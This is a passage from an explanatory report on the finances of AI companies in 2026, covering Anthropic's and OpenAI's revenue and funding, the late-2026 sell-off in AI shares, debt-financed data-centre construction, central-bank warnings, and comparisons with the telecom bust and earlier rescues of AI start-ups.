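Those five customers each account for about 5 per cent of revenue on average, or $850 million in the third quarter. If one left and Anthropic could not reduce its compute costs, its adjusted profit of $2.5 billion would fall by a third. A customer on a metered contract can reduce profit by a similar amount just by using the model less.

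Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. Much of that spending is not under long-term contract, so customers can reduce or stop it with little or no notice.

Switching between AI models is often easy because many programs need few changes to send the same request to another company's model. The reception of GPT-6.2 shows how quickly switching can affect revenue. Several early testers disliked the model, and one did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. The Wall Street Journal attributed OpenAI's flat revenue at least partly to the model's poor reception. Two months is a short period, though, and competition from Google and price cuts across the market may also have contributed.

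Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If customers had used the models just as much without these reductions, revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47. OpenAI's price cuts, by contrast, seem to have helped it win business in the third quarter. When one lab gains customers by cutting prices, its competitors may have to do the same, while their compute contracts still cost as much as before.

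Anthropic's dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models, is also a risk. Their marketplaces handle nearly half of its revenue, and they supply at least $276 billion of its computing. They have good reason to keep Anthropic in business because it owes them so much, but relying on them for both customers and capacity leaves it in a weak bargaining position.

At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company's second-quarter revenue. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower token prices in return for non-cancellable multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts make its income more fixed, like its costs, but the lower prices mean it must sell more tokens to pay for the same compute.

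## The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, closed on December 4, 2026 about 12 per cent below its October record. Some companies that make AI chips or rent out data centres fell much further. OpenAI lowered the price of its shares and still struggled to find enough buyers. Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record, and two weeks later its shares had risen by almost half.

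### Two months of falls and rebounds

The table shows the index's closing levels. The first two are estimates, worked backwards from reported percentage falls.

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|
| October record | about 27,600 | – |
| November 4 | about 25,730 | 7% |
| November 5 | 24,315 | 12% |
| December 3 | 24,773 | 10% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12% |

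Shares were already falling before the midterm elections on November 3. The Dow Jones rose 3 per cent the day after the vote, but the Nasdaq ended that day about 7 per cent below its record.

On November 5 it lost another 5.5 per cent, which put it in a correction (a fall of more than 10 per cent from a recent peak). The broader S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq-100, which contains the largest companies on the exchange, lost about $2.3 trillion in value in one session.

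Two weeks later, the Nasdaq had its steepest weekly fall since 2020. It dropped 10 per cent in the week to November 20, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. That week Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, but its shares still fell 23 per cent.

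Nvidia rose 30 per cent on November 23, but the recovery was uneven. Two days later Amazon fell 3 per cent and Oracle 5 per cent. Even so, by December 3 the Nasdaq was a little higher than after the November 5 fall.

It lost that gain on December 4. The Wall Street Journal had reported late the previous day that OpenAI was almost 20 per cent behind its internal revenue target, and Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. The Philadelphia index of chip companies fell 6.4 per cent, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻.

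| | November 5 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −2.4% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −7.8% |
| AMD, another chipmaker | −17.3% | −8.0% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity | −9.8% | −12% |

Nvidia's market value reached a record of about $5.7 trillion on October 6. By mid-November it had fallen by more than 30 per cent, or nearly $2 trillion, according to the opinion article *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). The shares then fell as low as $125 before the rebound.

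Shares in Oracle, a software company that has become an important builder of AI data centres, fell on December 4 to their lowest price in more than three years (The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026)). CoreWeave's share price falls on November 5 and December 4 alone add up to 21 per cent. Its lenders were already worried in October, when the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 per cent, a level that usually means investors see a serious risk of default.

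### What might have caused it

Commentators have proposed several causes, and each fits some of the falls better than others.

Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off are the best explanation for the fall on December 4. CoreWeave, which has OpenAI as a customer, fell more than Nvidia. Its competitors Nebius and IREN each lost 11 per cent, so investors were worried about more than one company's contract. But Anthropic rose 4 per cent the same day, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026). Investors seem to have doubted OpenAI's ability to pay its suppliers more than they doubted demand for AI in general.

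The doubts also concern the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Croucher cites the European Central Bank (ECB), which found that most American hyperscalers began spending more cash on AI this year than their operations bring in. The ECB also cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. These companies' earnings have so far broadly matched expectations, so the doubts are about future profits.

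Higher interest rates make such distant profits worth less today. An investor who wants a return of 8 per cent a year will pay $46 now for $100 of profit in ten years. If the investor wants 9 per cent, the price falls to $42, a drop of 9 per cent. The same change takes less than 1 per cent off the value of a profit due next year. AI companies lose more value than most because much of their expected profit is far in the future.

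Interest rates help explain why AI shares were vulnerable, but they didn't set off the falls on November 5 and December 4. The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from 4.84 per cent on the first date to 5.02 per cent on the second. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates again on December 9, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). But on both days when AI shares fell, the yield fell slightly too, as investors moved money into government bonds for safety.

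Stanciuc links the November 5 fall to public opposition to data centres, since voters in the midterm elections had backed limits on them. Croucher cites research showing that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Limits on construction would hurt companies that supply new sites, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell 7.5 per cent that day. The timing fits this explanation poorly, though, because the Dow had risen strongly the day after the vote. Limits should also make existing data centres more valuable by reducing competition, yet CoreWeave fell almost 10 per cent, perhaps because it needs to build more data centres to grow.

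Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company that authorities are investigating over alleged breaches of export controls. Nvidia's shares had closed at $173.73 the day before and fell as much as 28 per cent while he was away, according to figures in Deutscher (2026), *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*. The board reinstated him on November 23, and the shares rose 30 per cent that day. Since their low was $125, the rise took them to at least $162.50 and recovered at least three-quarters of the loss.

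Most of Nvidia's loss during his absence therefore seems to have come from the leadership crisis. The crisis cannot explain the earlier fall, since the shares had dropped 9.3 per cent a week before he resigned. The crisis returned on December 4, when Nvidia confirmed that its quarterly report would be late and disclosed a serious weakness in its internal controls over financial reporting, so it is hard to say how much of that day's fall in chip shares was due to OpenAI.

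A glut of servers would be more damaging than any of these, because it would mean companies had built too much. Nvidia has agreed that until 2032 it will buy capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, which suggests the companies take the risk seriously. In October, Nvidia's older H100 chips rented for about a fifth less than their owners typically advertised. Customers could evidently bargain, but one month's prices are not enough to tell whether rents are falling.

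Other evidence points to a shortage. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing capacity in the third quarter. Micron, which makes memory chips for data centres, had sold three-quarters of its 2027 production by late November, and its chief executive expected the memory shortage to get worse. Older chips could be easy to rent while newer ones and memory remain scarce, so a fall in H100 rents would not prove that the whole industry had overbuilt.

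### OpenAI looks for $20 billion

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. In September it sought another $30 billion from investors, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had lowered its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and was still struggling to complete the round, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

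Kitson expects SoftBank and Sequoia, two large technology investors, to take part. But some of OpenAI's backers were annoyed that the company presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. Advisers to wealthy clients described an unprecedented lack of interest. Critics questioned OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments and how it calculates annualised revenue. Some analysts think it may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless markets improve.

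The lower valuation would dilute OpenAI's existing owners only slightly more in this round. Selling $20 billion of new shares at $1.25 trillion gives the buyers about 1.6 per cent of the company, and at half that valuation they would get 3.1 per cent. A lower valuation matters more for later rounds, because OpenAI expects to keep burning cash for years. If it needed another $100 billion, the existing owners would give up 7.4 per cent at $1.25 trillion and 13.8 per cent at half that. A low price now could also become the starting point for negotiations over the listing.

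The difficulty of raising the money also matters more than the money itself. At the expected cash burn of $45 billion a year, $20 billion would last a little over five months, and OpenAI already has a reported $130 billion. If it can't raise another 15 per cent of that, suppliers and lenders will wonder whether it could raise a much larger sum later.

Minevich presents OpenAI's trouble as part of a wider decline. Global investment in AI companies was $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third. However, if the first figure includes all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised, other companies raised about $117 billion that quarter. Their total would then have risen in the second quarter before falling in the third, so the figures are weaker evidence of a steady decline than they seem.

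### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, as American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. It had sold its shares at $83 each, less than many had expected, and they closed the first day at just over $97 (Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). It set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors (Revell (2026), *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

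Reports differ on how much the listing raised. Stan says Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, which at $83 each comes to $81.3 billion. Deutscher gives a total of more than $93 billion. Banks that manage a listing usually have an over-allotment option, which lets them buy up to 15 per cent more shares at the same price. Full use of that option would bring the total to $93.5 billion, so Deutscher's figure probably includes those shares and Stan's does not.

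The next table shows how investors' valuation of Anthropic changed. *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), published by the French financial site ABC Bourse, valued the company at almost $2.2 trillion when its shares traded at $122.14. This implies about 18 billion shares, and the other valuations in the table are estimated from that count.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate valuation |
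|---|---|---|
| Listing price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| November 19, close | $97 | $1.7 trillion |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| December 3, during trading | $122.14 | $2.2 trillion |

Anthropic's valuation fell below its listing level within days and was well above it a week later. The low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On December 4, when most AI shares fell, Anthropic rose for the seventh trading day in a row.

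These prices may be less informative about the company than they seem. The shares sold in the listing, even with the over-allotment, are only about 6 per cent of the total, so fairly few buyers can move the price a lot. The German article *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) predicts that Anthropic's coming entry into the Nasdaq-100 will push the price higher. Funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares whatever they think of the company's prospects, and other investors may be buying in advance.

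Even so, the listing made OpenAI's fundraising harder. Investors who want to own part of a leading lab can now buy shares in Anthropic, which nearly covers its costs, and sell them on any trading day. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would be valued at 25 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic listed at about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, although it was growing faster than OpenAI and losing much less. By December 3 investors were paying about 32 times that revenue for Anthropic and still hesitating over OpenAI. Sam Altman told Semafor in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That may be true of the industry, but it is not true of OpenAI's funding round.

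### How suppliers can pass losses on to each other

Many AI companies have invested in their own customers. Suppose a chipmaker pays $720 million for new shares in Marlow, the invented company, and Marlow spends the whole sum on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $720 million of sales, although the money was originally its own. If investors later halve Marlow's valuation, the chipmaker's stake loses $360 million in value. The chipmaker may also lose Marlow's next order if Marlow can no longer raise enough money to pay for it.

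Such an arrangement can make sense for both sides if Marlow later earns the money back from its customers. But outsiders cannot easily tell how many chips Marlow would have bought without the investment. In the foreword to the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warns that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own part of Anthropic and include changes in the value of their stakes in their reported profits. If Anthropic's valuation fell from its December 3 level back to its November low, a company's pre-tax profit would fall by almost $9 billion for every 1 per cent of Anthropic it owned. The company would lose no cash, but the lower profit could reduce its share price.

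Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data centre campus in Ohio that developers are building for OpenAI. The maximum is almost as large as Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. If OpenAI could not pay its rent, Nvidia might have to pay instead. OpenAI would probably be buying fewer chips by then too, so Nvidia would face the bill just as its own sales were falling, which bankers call wrong-way risk.

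Since the sell-off, Nvidia has said it will be "disciplined and selective" about this kind of support. That would make Nvidia's finances safer but remove a source of money for the companies that buy its chips.

### Data centres and the lenders behind them

A company that wants to build a data centre often signs up a tenant first, then borrows against the rent. In an example with invented figures, a lab promises to pay a developer $2.6 billion a year in rent for a data centre that costs $10 billion to build. The developer borrows $8 billion of that cost for five years at 8 per cent interest.

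| Billions of dollars a year | As planned | A new tenant pays a quarter less | The loan costs 16 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 2.60 | 1.95 | 2.60 |
| Running costs | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Loan payments | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.44 |
| Left for the developer | 0.20 | −0.45 | −0.24 |

As long as the lab pays its rent, the developer makes a small profit and owns the site free of debt after five years. If the lab fails and a new tenant pays a quarter less, the developer cannot meet its loan payments and the lender may lose money. In the last column, lenders want 16 per cent interest from the start, about what CoreWeave's bonds yielded in October. The rent then does not cover the cost, so the developer does not build, and the chipmaker loses a sale even though the lab still wants the capacity.

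A drop in share prices can reduce construction. When a lab's revenue disappoints, lenders doubt that it can meet its contracts, so they charge data center developers more to borrow. Developers then order fewer chips, which leaves chipmakers with less profit to invest in labs. The lab can also find it harder to get the computing capacity it needs to grow.

Reuters put the chance that CoreWeave will default within five years at nearly 63 per cent, according to Minevich. If the estimate comes from market prices, as such figures usually do, it is probably too high, because those prices also include the extra return investors want for taking a risk. But CoreWeave must pay the higher interest rate investors demand on any new borrowing, even if they turn out to be wrong about a default.

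A well-known tenant lowers the cost of borrowing to build a data centre. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a joint venture that is 80 per cent owned by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. This kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The project's bonds yielded 6.58 per cent. OpenAI has no official credit rating, which makes it harder to borrow cheaply.

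### What the central banks found

In May 2026 the ECB's main concern was private credit, loans made by investment funds instead of banks. It warned that if AI brought in less cash than expected, private credit could spread the losses to European financial institutions (Asia Business Daily's *ECB*). The Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported that the ECB also thought large AI companies might be overvalued.

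By November the ECB had estimated that eight companies, including Anthropic, had commitments of more than $4 trillion that did not appear on their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026, Lichtenberg reports. The estimate appears in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a box in the ECB's review. Many of the commitments are contracts to use data centres that other companies own. American accounting rules keep a lease off the tenant's balance sheet until the tenant can use the building, although the developer may already have borrowed against it.

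The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of such obligations at seven companies. Most of the companies can probably pay, and they get computing capacity in return, so neither total is a forecast of losses. The ECB's total may also count some capacity twice. For example, if Anthropic promises to rent computing power from Google and Google leases a building to provide it, the total could include both contracts.

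Puga and her colleagues compare the boom with the years before the financial crisis of 2008. They point out that companies again have obligations that work like debt without being counted as debt, and that loans can last longer than the equipment they pay for. They expect the full debt to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets if earnings disappoint, which could lower the companies' credit ratings.

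By October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023, according to 樊 (2026), who summarises the Federal Reserve's report in *美联储重磅报告*. Such borrowing made up about 31 per cent of new bonds from financially strong companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have almost $1 trillion at stake in companies and funds connected with AI computing, including power companies.

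The ECB thinks European banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI shares and bonds, though they could still lose money through investment funds and other institutions they deal with. On November 6, when the share sell-off was well under way, ECB president Christine Lagarde (2026) wrote in a letter that the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing had raised their own borrowing costs but had not significantly affected those of European governments. European investors had bought the new bonds without difficulty.

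### A passing panic or a longer fall

Dan Ives, a technology analyst whom Croucher quotes, called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and advised investors not to sell. The strongest evidence for his view is that sales have held up. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, Micron has sold most of next year's production, and the hyperscalers have broadly met earnings expectations. Most shares outside technology also did better on December 4, whereas a general financial crisis would normally hurt them too.

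Nvidia's quick recovery on November 23 also supports Ives's view, since neither the chips nor their buyers had changed over the weekend. Even a slowdown in spending could help. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners told Reuters that it would leave the hyperscalers with more cash and make the boom last longer. But it would help CoreWeave and the chipmakers less, since the cash a hyperscaler saves is often revenue one of its suppliers loses.

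One argument for a longer fall is that shares are still expensive. In its November 13 report, the Federal Reserve found that the S&P 500's price was high compared with its companies' earnings, and that investors were getting unusually little extra return for choosing shares over safe bonds. They were also accepting less extra interest than usual on company bonds. The worst week for shares came after the report, but the S&P 500 still closed on December 4 only about 1 per cent below its November 5 level. If investors start to want normal rewards for risk, both shares and company bonds could fall further, even if AI companies keep growing.

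In a survey for the same report, 87 per cent of the investors and analysts who responded named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent in May (赵 (2026), *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*). The danger may have grown, or people may simply have noticed it once prices fell. Minevich expects many data centre projects to get into trouble between 2028 and 2031, long after the present sell-off.

So far, the evidence suggests that investors are separating stronger AI companies from weaker ones rather than abandoning the whole industry. They have marked down companies with heavy debts or doubtful customers, while paying more for Anthropic than ever. That could change if borrowing also became much more expensive for hyperscalers, which supply much of the labs' computing capacity, because they could no longer make up for what weaker developers fail to build. OpenAI has enough cash to wait for a better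 price, but the companies that borrowed to build its data centres must keep repaying their loans in the meantime.

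## How earlier booms and AI start-ups ended

The companies that built America's telecom networks in the late 1990s also borrowed heavily before they had enough customers. Many went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and eventually carried far more traffic. Most AI start-ups that could not keep paying for frontier models fared better, because richer companies or new investors helped them.

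### The telecom boom and bust

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to more competition while fibre optics, digital wireless networks and dial-up internet were advancing quickly. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that these changes made the industry's future very hard to forecast, and that the market's forecasts were badly wrong. It dates the start of the boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000.

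The best-known error was the claim, repeated by many people in the industry, that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and a colleague estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow to about 2,000 times its original level at the first rate and eight times at the second.

Several companies often built fibre networks for the same expected customers. Gerena, writing for the Richmond Fed, quotes a consultant who couldn't drive down a major street in Washington without passing a trench. Companies were laying fibre beside lines that competitors had laid a month earlier, and the mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

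Telecom companies duplicated each other's intercity networks less than their mileage totals suggested, because they swapped and leased capacity on each other's routes. Two companies that each owned 5,000 miles could both claim to have 10,000. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separates owned miles from shared ones and finds that companies expanded too much through swaps and leases, but not through construction.

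Companies that had borrowed heavily went bankrupt when growth disappointed. WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. It was the largest American bankruptcy up to that time. The business survived under the name MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006. McLeodUSA, once worth more than $5 billion, went through bankruptcy in 2002 and again in 2005, according to Caslon Analytics, and one private equity firm lost over $1 billion on it.

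The satellite telephone company Iridium shows that a network can survive its builder's bankruptcy. Iridium invested about $6 billion, launched its service in November 1998 and was bankrupt by August 1999. New owners bought it for $25 million, and it still operates today. To earn 15 per cent a year on their money, the original investors would have needed an annual profit of $900 million, while the new owners needed less than $4 million.

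O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, concludes that demand for telecom capacity eventually caught up and the investment did not go to waste, but does not say when. YouTube, which helped make online video popular, appeared in 2005, and Netflix began streaming in 2007. A company that borrowed in 1999 would have paid interest for six to eight years before those services existed. American networks may now be too small. The Fiber Broadband Association, a trade body with an interest in selling more fibre, estimates that the country may need to expand its routes from 95,000 miles to 187,000 by 2029 to support AI and data centres.

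### How far the comparison holds for AI

O'Trakoun compares inflation-adjusted investment over the first eleven quarters of each boom. Investment in communications equipment rose by 37 per cent between early 1995 and the third quarter of 1997. Investment in information processing equipment and software rose by 23 per cent from late 2022 to mid-2025. He considers the two paths similar. The later figure includes many computers and programs that have nothing to do with AI, so spending on AI probably grew much faster.

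Construction began earlier in this boom than in the 1990s boom. Annual spending on data centres almost tripled over those eleven quarters, from $8.7 billion to $25.4 billion. At the same stage of the 1990s boom, spending on telecom buildings had risen by only 8 per cent, and it did not surge until 1999.

Like the telecom builders, AI companies also rely on debt and uncertain forecasts. Croucher cites a European Central Bank warning that a debt-funded boom can end in overbuilding and losses for creditors even if AI transforms the economy.

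The most important physical difference is that chips lose value much faster than fibre. Suppose a company builds twice as much capacity as its customers need. If demand grows at a yearly rate g, the capacity will be full after:

years = ln(2) / ln(1 + g)

The next table uses invented depreciation rates of 5 per cent a year for fibre and 30 per cent a year for chips.

| Growth in demand a year | Years until capacity is full | Value left in fibre | Value left in chips |
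|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 82% | 26% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 92% | 54% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 95% | 70% |

Owners of chips can't wait for slow demand as owners of fibre can, because most of their investment would be gone before the customers arrived. The buildings and power connections last longer than the chips, so a bankrupt data centre would still be worth something to a buyer with new chips.

A loss of 30 per cent a year may be too pessimistic while chips are scarce. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 that is never idle earns about $24,000 a year before running costs, not far below what many buyers paid for it. The rental price would fall in a glut, when an owner in debt would most need the income.

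Demand is the strongest argument against the comparison with earlier booms, since Anthropic's paying customers already need more computing capacity than its long-term contracts provide. But some of the labs' demand for computing depends on investors' money. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, its suppliers could lose a large part of their orders even while ChatGPT kept all its users.

### Stability AI and its unpaid bills

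Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images, in August 2022. It raised $101 million that year at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Silicon Canals. Anyone could download the model, which made it popular but brought in little money. The Decoder, citing Forbes, reports that a company forecast from October 2023 showed costs of $153 million, including $99 million for compute, and revenue of $11 million. The company had less than $4 million in cash, enough for about ten days at that rate.

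Stability AI had already stopped paying some of its bills. According to DatacenterDynamics, it underpaid Amazon's cloud business by $1 million for July, did not plan to pay $7 million for August, and owed Google and CoreWeave another $1.6 million. Its managers hoped to earn $139 million in 2024 by reselling computing capacity. That would have been 98 per cent of revenue, with about $3 million coming from everything else.

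Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, resigned as chief executive in March 2024. The core team behind Stable Diffusion also left, and some of its members started a competitor, Black Forest Labs. The company lost more than $30 million on revenue of less than $5 million in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*.

New investors committed $80 million that June. CCStartup, citing the Wall Street Journal, says suppliers forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from $300 million of future obligations, a total of about five times the new investment. A supplier that enforces a compute commitment against a company with no money may recover very little, and in 2024 cloud companies could also expect to rent the capacity to someone else.

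Stability AI's new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, promised to keep releasing open models and to serve large companies (Stability AI, 2024). In August 2026 the company raised another $76 million, bringing the total under Akkaraju to $232 million (Stability AI, 2026). The investors included the video game publisher Electronic Arts and the three largest record companies. Dina (2026) notes that Stability AI did not disclose a valuation, still faces copyright cases and has narrowed its ambitions. It once promised AI models for whole nations and now makes tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment.

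Stability AI still publishes some open models, including a family of music models in 2026. People who had downloaded Stable Diffusion could keep using it throughout the company's crisis because it ran on their own computers, whereas users of a hosted chatbot would lose access if the provider shut it down.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

Inflection AI set out in 2022 to create "personal AI for everyone" and raised about $1.5 billion. Its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be more emotionally intelligent than its competitors. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist.

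Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets out the terms of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, but not the prices, in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and, separately, for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It also increased Inflection's line of credit and lent it engineers for a transition period. MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* (2024) puts the whole deal at $650 million.

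Inflection lacked users more than money. The CMA found that its chatbot, Pi, was broadly as capable as many competitors, but that Inflection had been unable to keep its user base growing. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. Inflection kept Pi but lost most of the team that built it, and turned towards business customers.

Adept, which was developing agents to operate office software, had raised more than $400 million. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of the team, and licensed its technology for a reported $330 million. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for new models. The remaining company kept its product but stopped trying to build its own general models.

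Google's deal with Character.AI two months later was the largest of the three. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence, rehired founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and hired about 30 of the company's 130 employees. The deal bought out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the 2023 figure. Character.AI kept its app and most of its staff, but it lost the founders who had led its work on models, and it began relying more on other developers' models.

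Offers for Character.AI in its 2026 bankruptcy total about $52 million, or 2 per cent of the valuation at which its investors sold in a deal with Google two years earlier. Lawsuits and further losses explain part of the drop, but Google was evidently paying more for the researchers and their technology than for the app.

In these deals, the buyer gets the researchers quickly, leaves behind products it does not want, and may avoid some of the start-up's legal problems. The investors get their money back, sometimes with a profit. Users have less protection, because the start-up still runs the product but may no longer have the people or money to improve it.

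Healthy companies have made similar deals, so such a deal is not by itself evidence that a start-up has run out of money. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of AI chips, and hired its founder, for a reported total of $20 billion.

### How competition authorities responded

The CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger even though Inflection still existed. It looked at whether a business activity had moved to Microsoft. AI technology can become obsolete quickly without further development, so a team that knows how to develop it can be the core of the business. The CMA said that hiring such a team, even without other assets, might be enough for it to investigate.

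The regulator then cleared the deal. Pi was too small to put much pressure on Microsoft's Copilot or OpenAI's ChatGPT, and competitors could easily copy its features. A struggling start-up is therefore easier to take over, because losing a weak competitor does less harm to competition.

The timing also limited what the regulator could achieve. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) began formally in July and ended on September 4, more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring. Such a deal would be hard to reverse, since it would mean making researchers return to their former employer.

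The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but it dropped the case after a court ruling limited its power to review deals below the usual size thresholds. According to press reports, the US Federal Trade Commission informally looked into Amazon's hiring from Adept, and the Justice Department informally looked into Google's deal with Character.AI, both after the staff had already moved.

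Partnerships in which the start-up keeps its team are harder for regulators to treat as mergers. The test in British law is whether the larger company has at least "material influence" over the smaller one's policy, which the law firm Weil describes as the lowest of three levels of control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft did not have material influence over the French lab Mistral. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) ended in March 2025 with a decision that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

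### xAI's move into SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI needed far more money than the companies that made deals in 2024, but could still raise it. In January 2026 it raised $20 billion at a $230 billion valuation (Singh, 2026, *Elon Musk merges SpaceX and xAI in USD 1.25 trillion deal*). Weeks later SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought the whole company.

When SpaceX acquired xAI, the two boards valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share (Reuters, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, 2026), giving them about 20 per cent of the combined company. If the boards had valued xAI at half as much, its investors would have received about 11 per cent, leaving more of the company to SpaceX's existing shareholders.

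Musk controlled both companies, and neither had a market price. Morgan Stanley advised both sides and gave no formal opinion on whether the valuations were fair, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima (2026). People familiar with the deal said xAI's need for capital was one reason for it. Several executives had already left over concerns about the company's management and finances.

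SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent another $7.7 billion on equipment and other long-term assets, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that rate, January's $20 billion would have lasted only a little over half a year, even after allowing for the part of the loss that was depreciation, which uses no cash. SpaceX listed its shares in June and had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

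SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that this revenue includes rent from Anthropic and Google, which compete with SpaceX's chatbot, Grok. Another developer, Reflection AI, agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month, according to IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026).

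SpaceX has thus done on a huge scale what Stability AI once hoped to do. A lab that owns scarce computing capacity can earn money from it even if customers prefer a competitor's model, as long as that competitor can pay for the capacity. SpaceX's AI business still spent $16.4 billion on long-term assets that quarter, more than twice its revenue. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) cites the analyst Craig Moffett, who argues that such spending requires customers outside the technology industry.

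Grok's users kept their chatbot, but xAI's purpose changed. xAI had set out to build AI "to advance human comprehension and capabilities" (quoted in SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, 2026). After the merger, Musk told employees the company's immediate focus was to start launching AI satellites. SpaceX planned to dissolve xAI as a separate company (The Deep Dive, 2026) and now calls the business Super Intelligence.

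### Rescues while money was plentiful

The table compares the five companies. The amounts for Inflection, Adept and Character.AI rely at least partly on press reports.

| | Money raised before the deal | What the company or its investors received | Where the researchers went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | About $1.5 billion | $650 million | Almost all to Microsoft |
| Adept | Over $400 million | $330 million | Many to Amazon |
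| Character.AI | About $190 million | $2.7 billion | Founders and about 30 others to Google |
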